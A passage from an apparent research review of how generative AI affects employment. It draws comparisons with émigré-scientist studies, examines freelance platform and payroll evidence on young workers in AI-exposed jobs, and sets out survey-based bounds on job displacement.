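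| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −6% |
| Americans and Soviet émigrés together | 9,482 | 9,245 | −2% |

The top and bottom quarters differ by 60 points, but Americans as a whole fell only 6 per cent short of their forecast, a shortfall too small to tell apart from chance. The relative effect is therefore far larger than the total one. The people with the least overlap beat their forecast by a wide margin, either because they picked up posts and journal pages that others had lost or because the forecasts are not very good.

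Full overlap with the Soviets raised the yearly chance of giving up publishing by about half, and nearly all of that increase came from mathematicians less than ten years into their careers. Americans whose fields overlapped more were also more likely to change university. Those who left a department that had hired an émigré went to places that published 91 per cent fewer papers than the places other movers went to. That figure probably exaggerates the harm, because elite universities hired many of the émigrés, and almost anyone who leaves an elite department goes somewhere that publishes less. Among movers, the estimated link between overlap and the standing of the new university was too imprecise to tell us much.

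American mathematicians learned from the newcomers, and the share of their citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. But the number of faculty jobs hardly changed. Between 1990 and 1995 the full-time faculty of departments that award mathematics doctorates grew from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the 82 leading universities it shrank. Harvard's president and Arthur Jaffe, who chaired its mathematics department, asked 54 foundations for money to bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all of them refused.

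Journal space was also limited, and Soviet mathematicians could compete for it without emigrating. India received only eight Soviet émigrés, yet Indians in Soviet-style fields lost almost as much output as Americans did. Japan received seven, and its mathematicians had no measurable loss. Borjas and Doran attribute such differences partly to how often a country's mathematicians share journals with foreigners, but India and Japan score almost the same on that measure, so it can't be the whole explanation. Even so, a mathematician who stayed in Moscow and sent papers to American journals is a closer parallel to AI than one who took a job at Harvard.

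### Chemists who left Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and it did the same in Austria after annexing it in 1938. Of the 93 chemistry professors and lecturers who lost their posts, 26 later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares 60 technology classes in which these émigrés held American patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. It counts patents by American inventors from 1920 to 1970, excluding the émigrés' own.

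After 1933, American inventors took out about 75 more patents a year in each of the émigrés' patent classes than they otherwise would have, an increase of 31 per cent. Because the émigrés might have chosen promising fields once they arrived, Moser and colleagues predicted their fields from the patents that dismissed chemists had held before 1933, and the estimate rose to 71 per cent. The result is weaker when they allow each class to continue on its earlier trend, because many of the year-by-year estimates are then too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

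The gains went to newcomers. Americans who had already patented in the émigrés' fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent again. But about 58 more inventors a year entered each class, 35 per cent more than in the comparison classes, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Moser and colleagues point out that their result for established inventors agrees with that for mathematicians.

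So established scientists gained nothing in either case, and the professions differed mainly in what happened to people trying to enter them. New American doctorates in mathematics had an unemployment rate of 12 per cent in 1991. Moser and colleagues suggest that mathematicians competed for journal space and other resources that were "fixed in the short run". The patent office, by contrast, does not limit the number of patents it grants, and companies such as Kodak hired chemists to work on new products.

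This is a sensible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly, and the two studies measure different things. Borjas and Doran left out Americans who began publishing after 1989, while in chemistry new entrants accounted for the effect. That effect also did not peak until the 1950s. If AI makes a field grow, the growth may come too late for the people whose work AI replaced, and the new jobs may go to others.

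### Freelancers after ChatGPT

On a freelance platform such as Upwork, a client describes a project, freelancers bid for it, and the client makes no commitment to the winner beyond that project. Hui, Reshef and Zhou explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* why AI's effects might appear there first. Ordinary jobs combine many tasks under contracts that are slow to change, so a firm can start using AI without any change in its employment figures. On a freelance platform, a client who uses ChatGPT to write a product description never posts the job.

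In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu measured the change in job posts on a leading freelance platform. The sample was 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that is harder to automate. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives separate falls of 30 per cent for writing, 21 per cent for software and web development, and 10 per cent for engineering.

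The same review reports a much smaller effect from Hui, Reshef and Zhou's own research on Upwork, in which freelancers in exposed occupations got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less. Measuring jobs per freelancer instead of the number of job posts may explain part of the difference. If 100 freelancers share 100 jobs, and then the jobs fall to 79 and 19 freelancers give up, the remaining 81 have 0.98 jobs each. Jobs per freelancer have fallen by only 2 per cent, although 21 of the 100 jobs have gone.

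Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted freelance work by skill. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 per cent below its expected trend, with the largest drop in projects lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. Total demand on the platform rose. But demand for novices fell in the skills that complemented ChatGPT, so writers who had lost work would have had trouble moving into them.

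These studies mostly describe the first year or so of ChatGPT, when it was much less capable. The latest evidence is *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork. Both companies benefit if AI and freelancers turn out to be complements. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. The decline has continued, with content writing's share of posts falling from about 1.8 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 1.3 per cent a year later.

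Chin and colleagues also compared 63 kinds of work by how common each was in ChatGPT conversations and on Upwork. In 43 of them the pattern looked like substitution, because the work was relatively common in ChatGPT and its share of Upwork posts fell, or it was relatively rare in ChatGPT and its share rose. The shares of another 14 fell even though they were relatively rare in ChatGPT. Web development's share of all posts fell by two percentage points in a year, perhaps because the people who automate it use specialised coding agents instead of ChatGPT.

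Posts that involved AI had fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other posts in the same line of work. On hourly contracts they took 41 per cent more hours but offered only 1.5 per cent more per hour. If AI is the reason these projects are bigger, freelancers are getting more hours of work at nearly the same hourly rate. But clients with bigger projects may be more likely to ask for AI, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

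Some of this variety may depend on whether demand grows as prices fall, though this is an inference. A shop with ten products needs ten descriptions however cheap they become, so cheaper writing means less paid work for writers. But the same shop may want a lot of video once it can afford it, and job posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of Upwork.

### Three cents for every dollar

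Job posts do not show what clients did instead of hiring. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, an American company that handles other businesses' spending, to track firms that had paid a freelance platform in the first half of 2022. Freelance platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 per cent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent, a gain more than five times the platforms' loss. Most of the AI spending therefore cannot have come from the firms' freelance budgets.

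Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little. For each dollar that the heaviest users cut from freelance spending, relative to the lightest users, they spent three cents more on AI. In the next group the figure was 30 cents, though it was statistically significant only in the final quarter.

Three cents could mean that AI does a freelancer's work for almost nothing, or that much of the cut had nothing to do with AI. If AI accounted for only half of the cut, each dollar of work it did replace would cost six cents. Other causes quite likely explain part of the cut. A firm that paid somebody to build a website in spring 2022 may not have needed a freelancer in 2025, and the firms that used freelancers most had the most spending to cut. Stevens notes that those firms' freelance spending had already fallen between late 2021 and early 2022,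 before ChatGPT existed. The three cents also leave out the wages of staff who run the AI.

### Why the freelance figures do not scale up

Freelance platforms show displacement clearly because a buyer can stop buying overnight. Applying percentages from these platforms to the whole labour market would badly mislead. If AI takes over a third of a staff writer's tasks, an employer with one writer still needs someone to do the rest, and may give that writer other work to fill the time. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, examined a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, the advertised jobs contained less work that AI could do. Employers' shift towards other kinds of jobs accounted for 52 per cent of the decline, but 39 per cent came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs, which a count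 of freelance posts would miss.

Freelancers who lose work also move to other markets, which distorts the comparison between affected and unaffected markets. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) reports that after ChatGPT's release, demand fell about as much in programming-heavy markets as in others, but the supply of freelancers fell much less in the programming-heavy ones. This is probably because ChatGPT lets people without much training write code, so some freelancers who had lost other work took up programming.

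Suppose 1,000 programmers share 1,000 jobs, and the jobs fall to 800. If 150 former writers become programmers, there are 0.70 jobs per person instead of 0.80. This shifts some of the harm from writers to programmers, so comparing the two groups would understate the harm to writers. Moser and colleagues cite later work by Borjas and Doran showing that many American mathematicians similarly moved out of the fields the Soviets had entered.

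Many freelancers live far from their clients, so no single country's employment figures would show their losses. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who use AI tools to compete for clients in richer countries. Those clients could use the same tools instead of hiring them. If an American firm stops commissioning articles from a writer in Dhaka, the writer loses income but American employment does not change.

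Researchers also cannot see all the demand for a kind of work in one platform's data. A client who stops posting writing jobs on Upwork may have moved to another platform or given the writing to an employee who now uses ChatGPT. In the second case, neither Upwork's data nor the employer's payroll would show both the freelancer's lost work and the employee's extra work.

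## US payroll records and young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Freelancers are a small part of the workforce, and most people's jobs appear in employers' payroll records. ADP, the largest American payroll company, works for firms that employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to look for early signs of harm from AI. Miners once took canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people, and the three Stanford economists suspect that young office workers may give a similar warning. The first version of the study, published in August 2025, reported a headline relative decline in employment of 13 per cent for workers aged 22 to 25. Revisions raised the figure to 16 per cent in November 2025 and 19 per cent in August 2026.

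### Thirty groups of workers

The three economists kept only the firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by an exposure score, built from GPT-4's ratings of individual tasks, and divided the ranking into fifths. The top fifth includes customer service staff, accountants, software developers and chief executives, and the bottom fifth includes health aides. They also split workers into six age bands, making thirty groups, and tracked how the size of each group changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

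The table applies their results to 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 430 | 473 | +10% |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | −2% |

The number of young people in exposed jobs fell by 11 per cent. If it had grown by 10 per cent, as it did in less exposed jobs, it would have reached 627. The actual number is 19 per cent lower than that, so the 19 per cent headline figure in the August 2026 revision is a shortfall compared with less exposed jobs.

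Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no sign of widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found that exposure was linked to falling employment only among younger workers.

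### What 13, 16 and 19 per cent are relative to

The first two headline figures came from comparisons inside firms. For each age band, the economists fitted an equation to the number of workers in each firm, exposure fifth and month:

log(expected number of workers) = α(firm, fifth) + β(firm, month) + γ(fifth, month)

The first term, α, is the firm's usual number of young workers in that fifth. The second, β, covers anything that changes the firm's young workforce by the same proportion in every fifth in a given month, such as a lost contract. Economists call it a firm-by-time control. The remaining term, γ, is the change in a fifth's young workforce since November 2022, relative to the least exposed fifth.

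An invented example shows what the control does. A software company and a hospital each employ 100 young people. Higher borrowing costs lead the software company to cut its young staff by a fifth across all jobs.

| Employer | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | 80 → 64 | 20 → 16 |
| Hospital | 20 → 20 | 80 → 80 |
| Both | 100 → 84 | 100 → 96 |

Across the two employers, exposed jobs have fallen 12.5 per cent behind the others, although neither employer treated the two groups of jobs differently. The equation attributes the software company's cut to β, so γ is zero. The control works less well if the company cancels its software projects but keeps its warehouse staff, because the cut then falls on one kind of job.

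The August 2026 headline uses no such control, so the three figures are not a single rising series.

| Version | Data up to | Published figure | Exposed group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth, same firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth, same firm |
| August 2026, headline | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed fifths | Three least exposed fifths, all firms |
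| August 2026, within firms | June 2026 | 7% | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth, same firm |

The equation's estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. In the November 2025 version, the estimated decline is 15 log points, or about 14 per cent. The published 16 per cent appears to be the same gap measured the other way round, as the least exposed fifth's lead over the most exposed fifth.

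On the simple measure, the shortfall grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank. The first version gave a decline of 11.7 log points, but when the economists applied the same method to the August 2026 data, they got 5.3, which could easily be chance. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth grew from 10.5 log points in the first version to 12.8 in the latest. Between the two versions, the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in some missing titles. They write that the within-firm estimates are the most sensitive to these changes.

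They prefer the simple measure because it needs no modelling choices, but it also includes every shock that hit employers of young programmers harder than employers of young nurses. The within-firm estimates remove many of those shocks and now suggest a decline of between about 5 and 12 per cent, depending on which fifth and which firms they cover. That range is a better guide to AI's possible effect than 19 per cent, though it is not very precise.

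The three economists have also become more cautious about causes. In their August 2025 abstract, they presented the facts as evidence consistent with an AI revolution starting to affect entry-level workers. That October, Chandar (2025) wrote in *AI and Labor Markets* that the work had persuaded him that AI may have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring. He added that nobody had run an experiment that varied AI adoption. In the August 2026 revision, the three call the facts "early, descriptive indicators" and not causal estimates. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

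### Young people who take other jobs

No source compares this study with immigration research, but its design resembles Borjas's 2003 comparison of workers grouped by schooling and experience. This study groups workers by age and AI exposure, so it also measures a relative effect.

Workers could rarely leave Borjas's groups, but a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer can take a job in a shop. Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that such moves enlarge the measured decline.

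In the example of 1,000 young workers, 52 of the 473 in less exposed jobs might have been in exposed ones if AI had never arrived. In that case, without AI, exposed jobs would have employed 559 young people and other jobs 421, both about 2 per cent fewer than at the start. AI would have reduced the number of young workers in exposed occupations by 52, or about 9 per cent, without reducing the total number of young people in work. The measured shortfall would still be 19 per cent, because each person who moves makes one group smaller and the other larger.

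If nobody moved, and AI had no effect on less exposed jobs, the same 19 per cent would mean 120 lost jobs. The total would be higher still if people without work spent less in shops and restaurants, and those businesses then hired fewer young staff. A reader cannot tell from the 19 per cent alone which of these cases is true.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether workers had begun to switch more often between jobs in different fifths of AI exposure, and found no meaningful change. This rules out a wave of young programmers leaving for less exposed work. But switching rates give little information about people who never got a first job in programming, because somebody who goes straight from university to a warehouse job has not switched.

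People may also have found exposed jobs at firms outside the study's sample of ADP clients, which are mostly larger employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's exposed jobs growing faster than their less exposed ones. Part of it may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. The three economists warn against applying the size of their estimate to the whole economy, partly because young people may have moved to other employers.

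### Work that people hand over to AI

The strongest sign that AI played a part in the decline comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude into automating uses, where people hand over a task such as formatting a document, and augmenting uses, where they learn from the model or ask it to check their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on each kind of use and on overall use of Claude, then estimated how each score was related to employment after November 2022.

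Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 10 points more in occupations that scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on automation. The gap was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. A higher augmentation score made no clear difference for young workers, but was associated with about 2 points of extra employment growth among those aged 41 to 49.

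Interest rates or pandemic schooling would not obviously produce this pattern. But Anthropic collected the conversations in 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline had happened. If employers had stopped hiring junior staff for other reasons, the remaining workers may have given the juniors' tasks to Claude, and the lack of junior staff would then have caused the automation. The augmentation score is also hard to interpret, because people hardly use Claude in most of the occupations that score lowest.

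Pay moved much less than employment. The economists found little difference in base salaries by age or exposure. Average pay can mislead when firms hire fewer low-paid workers, as it did on the Czech border, so they also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, people in more exposed jobs got slightly smaller rises at every age. Young recruits' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

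The standard model predicts lower pay for young workers if employers want fewer of them, but pay stayed flat. Employers may have been reluctant to cut starting salaries, as they often are in the short run. Base salary also leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly exposed and well-paid occupations. David Autor and Neil Thompson offer a third possibility, that AI raises pay where it takes over an occupation's easy tasks and lowers it where it takes over the hard ones, so the average hardly moves. Flat pay does not help to identify the cause, since a fall in demand for any other reason should also have lowered wages.

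### Interest rates and the hiring slump of 2022

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that rising interest rates explain the fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs better than AI does. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that online advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023, when few large companies were using AI. OpenAI did not launch its version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August.

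A general hiring freeze would look as if it targeted young workers, even if employers treated every age alike. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. A year later nobody is 22, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter, from 400 to 300. The group aged 26 to 30 still has 500, because last year's 25-year-olds have moved into it.

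This argument makes the stability of older workers' employment much weaker evidence for AI than it first appears. Iscenko and Curto Millet do not discuss how a one-year freeze would affect later years. If normal hiring of 22-year-olds resumed after the freeze, the youngest group would stay at 300 for about four years, until the missing cohort turned 26. A single bad year could therefore explain a gap that lasted until 2026, but not one that kept widening. The gap on the simple measure grew by four points in the year to June 2026, so hiring must have stayed weak for some reason.

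Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied in February that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. In the August revision they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at 18 points. Their sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies. Leaving out technology firms reduced the gap from about 19 points to 17 in the sample that starts in 2021, which suggests most of the decline happened elsewhere.

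In the February note, the three economists also conceded part of the point about timing. Within firms, the decline in employment of young workers in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and they wrote that other factors probably explained at least some of the earlier decline. A decline that began in 2024 would fit AI better, since more firms were using it by then. But the 19 per cent figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes the earlier losses.

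*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives a second estimate, based on government records of hiring and employment by age, industry and state. It compares the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI with the rest. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12.4 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in interest rates explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, which would leave about 9 of the 12.4 points unexplained. Exposed industries were not, on average, especially sensitive to such changes.

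Tucker's hiring figures fall immediately after ChatGPT's release, which supports the choice of that date but is odd if AI is the cause. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Some may have postponed hiring while they waited to see what it could do, but that is speculation. The immediate drop also conflicts with the within-firm estimates, in which the decline starts a year or more later.

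### Degrees and the pandemic boom

Most of the jobs that AI can do require a degree, unlike most of the jobs it can't. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 points to 9. In the sample that starts in 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

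Something other than AI may have hurt the market for graduates, such as students learning less during lockdowns. If so, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But language models are especially good at textbook knowledge, so jobs with a high share of graduates may simply be the ones AI can do. Adjusting for that share would then remove part of AI's effect. Borjas made a similar objection when his critics adjusted Miami wages for race. The three economists treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range.

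In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the pattern held for workers up to the age of 30. Poor university teaching cannot explain this gap. In occupations where more than 70 per cent have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure made less difference.

The starting date also matters, as it did for Mariel. Using firms with records since 2018, the economists found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, because office jobs survived the pandemic better. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points just reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. If the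 end of the boom explained the whole fall, it should have stopped at the old level.

ChatGPT's release is still a doubtful starting point because the decline was already under way, as Frank and colleagues argued from unemployment records. David Deming, a Harvard economist quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), dates the start of the fall in junior hiring to about six months before the release and concludes that something else caused it. Remote work is one candidate, since managers may find it harder to train beginners at a distance. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation with ADP's records, the link with AI became stronger, and remote work no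 longer predicted less junior hiring. Occupations that suit remote work are often exposed to AI as well, so a modest difference between two datasets could reverse the result.

### The recessions of 2001 and 2008

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government employment records to check whether young people in these industries had fallen behind before. They measured the same gap after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. The table gives changes in young people's employment in points.

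| Young workers | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Gap | −17.0 | −16.9 | −22.5 |

The recent gap is larger, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than ten points, so the difference may be due to chance. A large relative decline among young workers in these industries is clearly possible without AI.

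In the recent episode, unlike the two earlier ones, employment in the wider economy kept growing and older workers in the exposed industries kept their jobs. Both differences would fit a technology that replaces beginners. They would also fit a hiring slump without mass layoffs, because when employers stop hiring but dismiss nobody, only the youngest group shrinks.

### Fewer hires and few dismissals

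Employment of young people can fall because employers hire fewer of them or because more of them leave, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both. Hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 at every age. Young people in the most exposed occupations have not become more likely to leave than those in the least exposed, but hiring of young people has slowed more in the most exposed occupations.

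As on the Czech border, the loss came mainly from crowding out. But the older Germans lost jobs they already held, while older Americans in exposed occupations have not. The German records also followed people who were out of work, while ADP's cannot show what happened to people whom firms did not hire.

A hiring rate can also recover when the number of hires has not, because the rate is measured relative to employment. Tucker found that the rate for young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because those industries employed fewer young people. A firm with 500 young workers that hires 100 beginners a year has a hiring rate of 20 per cent. If its young staff shrinks to 400 and it hires 80, the rate is still 20 per cent.

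AI could plausibly reduce hiring first, because beginners bring mostly what they learned from books, which a language model also has, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. The three economists had a language model score jobs on both kinds of knowledge. They found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, and older people's grew faster in those that rely on experience. Once they account for degrees, the result for young people disappears but the result for older people remains.

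But hiring would also fall if fewer people left their jobs. Suppose a firm wants 100 staff and normally hires 20 people a year to replace those who leave. When the economy looks uncertain, only 14 leave, so the firm hires six fewer people even though it still wants 100 staff. Many of those six would have been beginners, because people who already have jobs are staying in them. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes the American labour market as having little hiring and little firing, with new entrants suffering first.

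A slow labour market would affect every occupation, but it may affect exposed ones more. People who need a degree usually start work at 22 or later, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs depends heavily on new hires, while many people in less exposed jobs started at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this but find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that do not require a degree, where entry ages are more alike. A slow labour market is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may well explain part of it.

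Someone who was not hired as a junior accountant at 23 in 2023 is 26 in 2026, and belongs to the next age band. If AI or a slow market only delayed such workers' first jobs, that band should recover as they find work. So far the evidence is mixed. For workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 5 points in the sample that starts in 2018, which could be due to chance, and 7 points in the one that starts in 2021, which probably isn't. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports from the economists' monthly updates that employment in highly exposed occupations was also shrinking by 1.7 per cent a year among workers aged 31 to 34, while it grew by 2 per cent among those aged 35 to 40.

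## Household surveys that find no effect of AI

ADP's payroll records omit people whom no firm hired. The Current Population Survey, which Card and Borjas used to study Miami, includes them because interviewers ask about everyone in a household, employed or not. It had about 80,000 respondents in January 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data on Shifts in Immigrant and Native-Born*. Most economists who have used it to look for harm from AI have found little or none.

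### Employment, unemployment and new graduates

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how workers are spread across occupations. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in jobs exposed to it should fall. In October 2025, using 33 months of data since ChatGPT's release, the lab's researchers reported that the shares in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had hardly changed. The unemployed were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs either. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers acknowledged that they could miss small disruptions, though not widespread ones. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the Budget Lab's 2026 update again found little relationship between exposure and employment, as did a follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations.

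Chandar used the same survey in June 2025 and found no clear decline in employment in exposed occupations. Two months later, he and two other economists reported a decline among young workers in ADP's records.

In *AI and Jobs*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers had not become more likely to leave the workforce or to move to less exposed occupations. The results were similar with four other exposure scores, except that on two of them, which language models had helped to produce, unemployment rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

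Stanford economists later extended the main comparison to 2026 in SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* They found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed. They fairly took this as a sign of a generally weaker labour market, but the most exposed group's advantage had shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08. If both calculations start from the same baseline, unemployment rose by about half a point among the most exposed workers in roughly a year and fell slightly among the least exposed, so a comparison starting in early 2025 would have found that exposed workers fared worse.

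In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic scored workers' exposure to AI using the tasks people give to Claude at work. They found no significant change in the gap between the unemployment rates of the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30 per cent whose tasks hardly appeared in Anthropic's data. They estimated they could detect a change of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was about 3 per cent, so they would notice if it doubled, as American unemployment did in the Great Recession, but might miss a rise to 3.5 per cent.

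Unemployment is also a poor measure of a slow loss of jobs, because most people do not stay unemployed for long. Suppose AI eliminates 1,000 jobs every month for 39 months, and a quarter of those losses leave somebody unemployed. Each month, 45 per cent of the unemployed find work or stop looking. The number unemployed because of AI levels off at about 560, even after 39,000 jobs have gone. These rates come from Meng and Chen, who calculate that, averaged over the period, the extra unemployed amount to less than 3 per cent of the jobs lost. A sudden wave of layoffs would be much easier to see in the unemployment figures.

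People who have never had a job are even harder to find in these figures, because the survey records an unemployed person's last occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, these young people have entered exposed occupations at a rate 14 per cent lower than in 2022. The drop is barely statistically significant, and there was none among older workers. This agrees with the payroll result, though some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college.

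Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided the problem by studying graduates aged 22 to 25, whatever their last job. They looked at June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work and firms were using AI more than ever. Unemployment among young graduates is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared that summer with earlier ones. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons, or when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching. Including this group, which they call the "sidelined unemployed", raises the rate by nearly two points.

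This is good evidence against the sudden collapse in graduate hiring that some executives had predicted for 2026, but weaker evidence against a moderate rise in graduate unemployment. Suppose the survey finds 1,000 graduates each summer and 80 of them are unemployed. Chance alone could move the rate by 1.7 points either way, and the change between two summers would have to exceed about 2.4 points to be statistically significant. Unemployment could therefore rise by almost a third without the change being significant. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, so they would understate any harm AI had done before 2026. Graduate unemployment was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before, according to New York Fed figures cited by SIEPR.

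### If employers turned all the time saved into job cuts

An estimate that is compatible with no effect may also be compatible with a large one. Meng and Chen asked how large a job loss the survey results rule out. They compared the results with a benchmark in which employers turn all the time AI saves into job cuts.

Workers report saving about 0.36 of an hour, or 22 minutes, for each hour they use AI. Suppose an occupation does a tenth of its work with AI. If employers cut staff by the whole of the time saved, the occupation loses about 3.6 per cent of its jobs. Meng and Chen call this full conversion. In their model,

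change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI

where a q of 0 means no jobs lost and a q of 0.36 means full conversion.

They then repeated the Budget Lab's comparison of exposed and less exposed occupations, using the survey's data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the exposed occupations grew by 1.3 per cent more than in the less exposed ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.0 per cent less to 7.6 per cent more.

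The limit this puts on q depends on how much more the exposed occupations used AI. The paper's figures imply a difference of about 13 percentage points of work time. Full conversion would leave exposed occupations 13 × 0.36, or about 4.7 per cent, behind the others. The survey cannot rule this out, because its interval extends to a shortfall of 5.0 per cent. Dividing 5.0 by 13 gives an upper bound on q of about 0.39.

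| Employment comparison | Largest q the survey allows | q at full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, early 2022 to early 2026 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Same, after removing the 2015–19 trend | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar's design, late 2022 to early 2025 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Same, after removing the 2015–19 trend | 0.50 | 0.35 |

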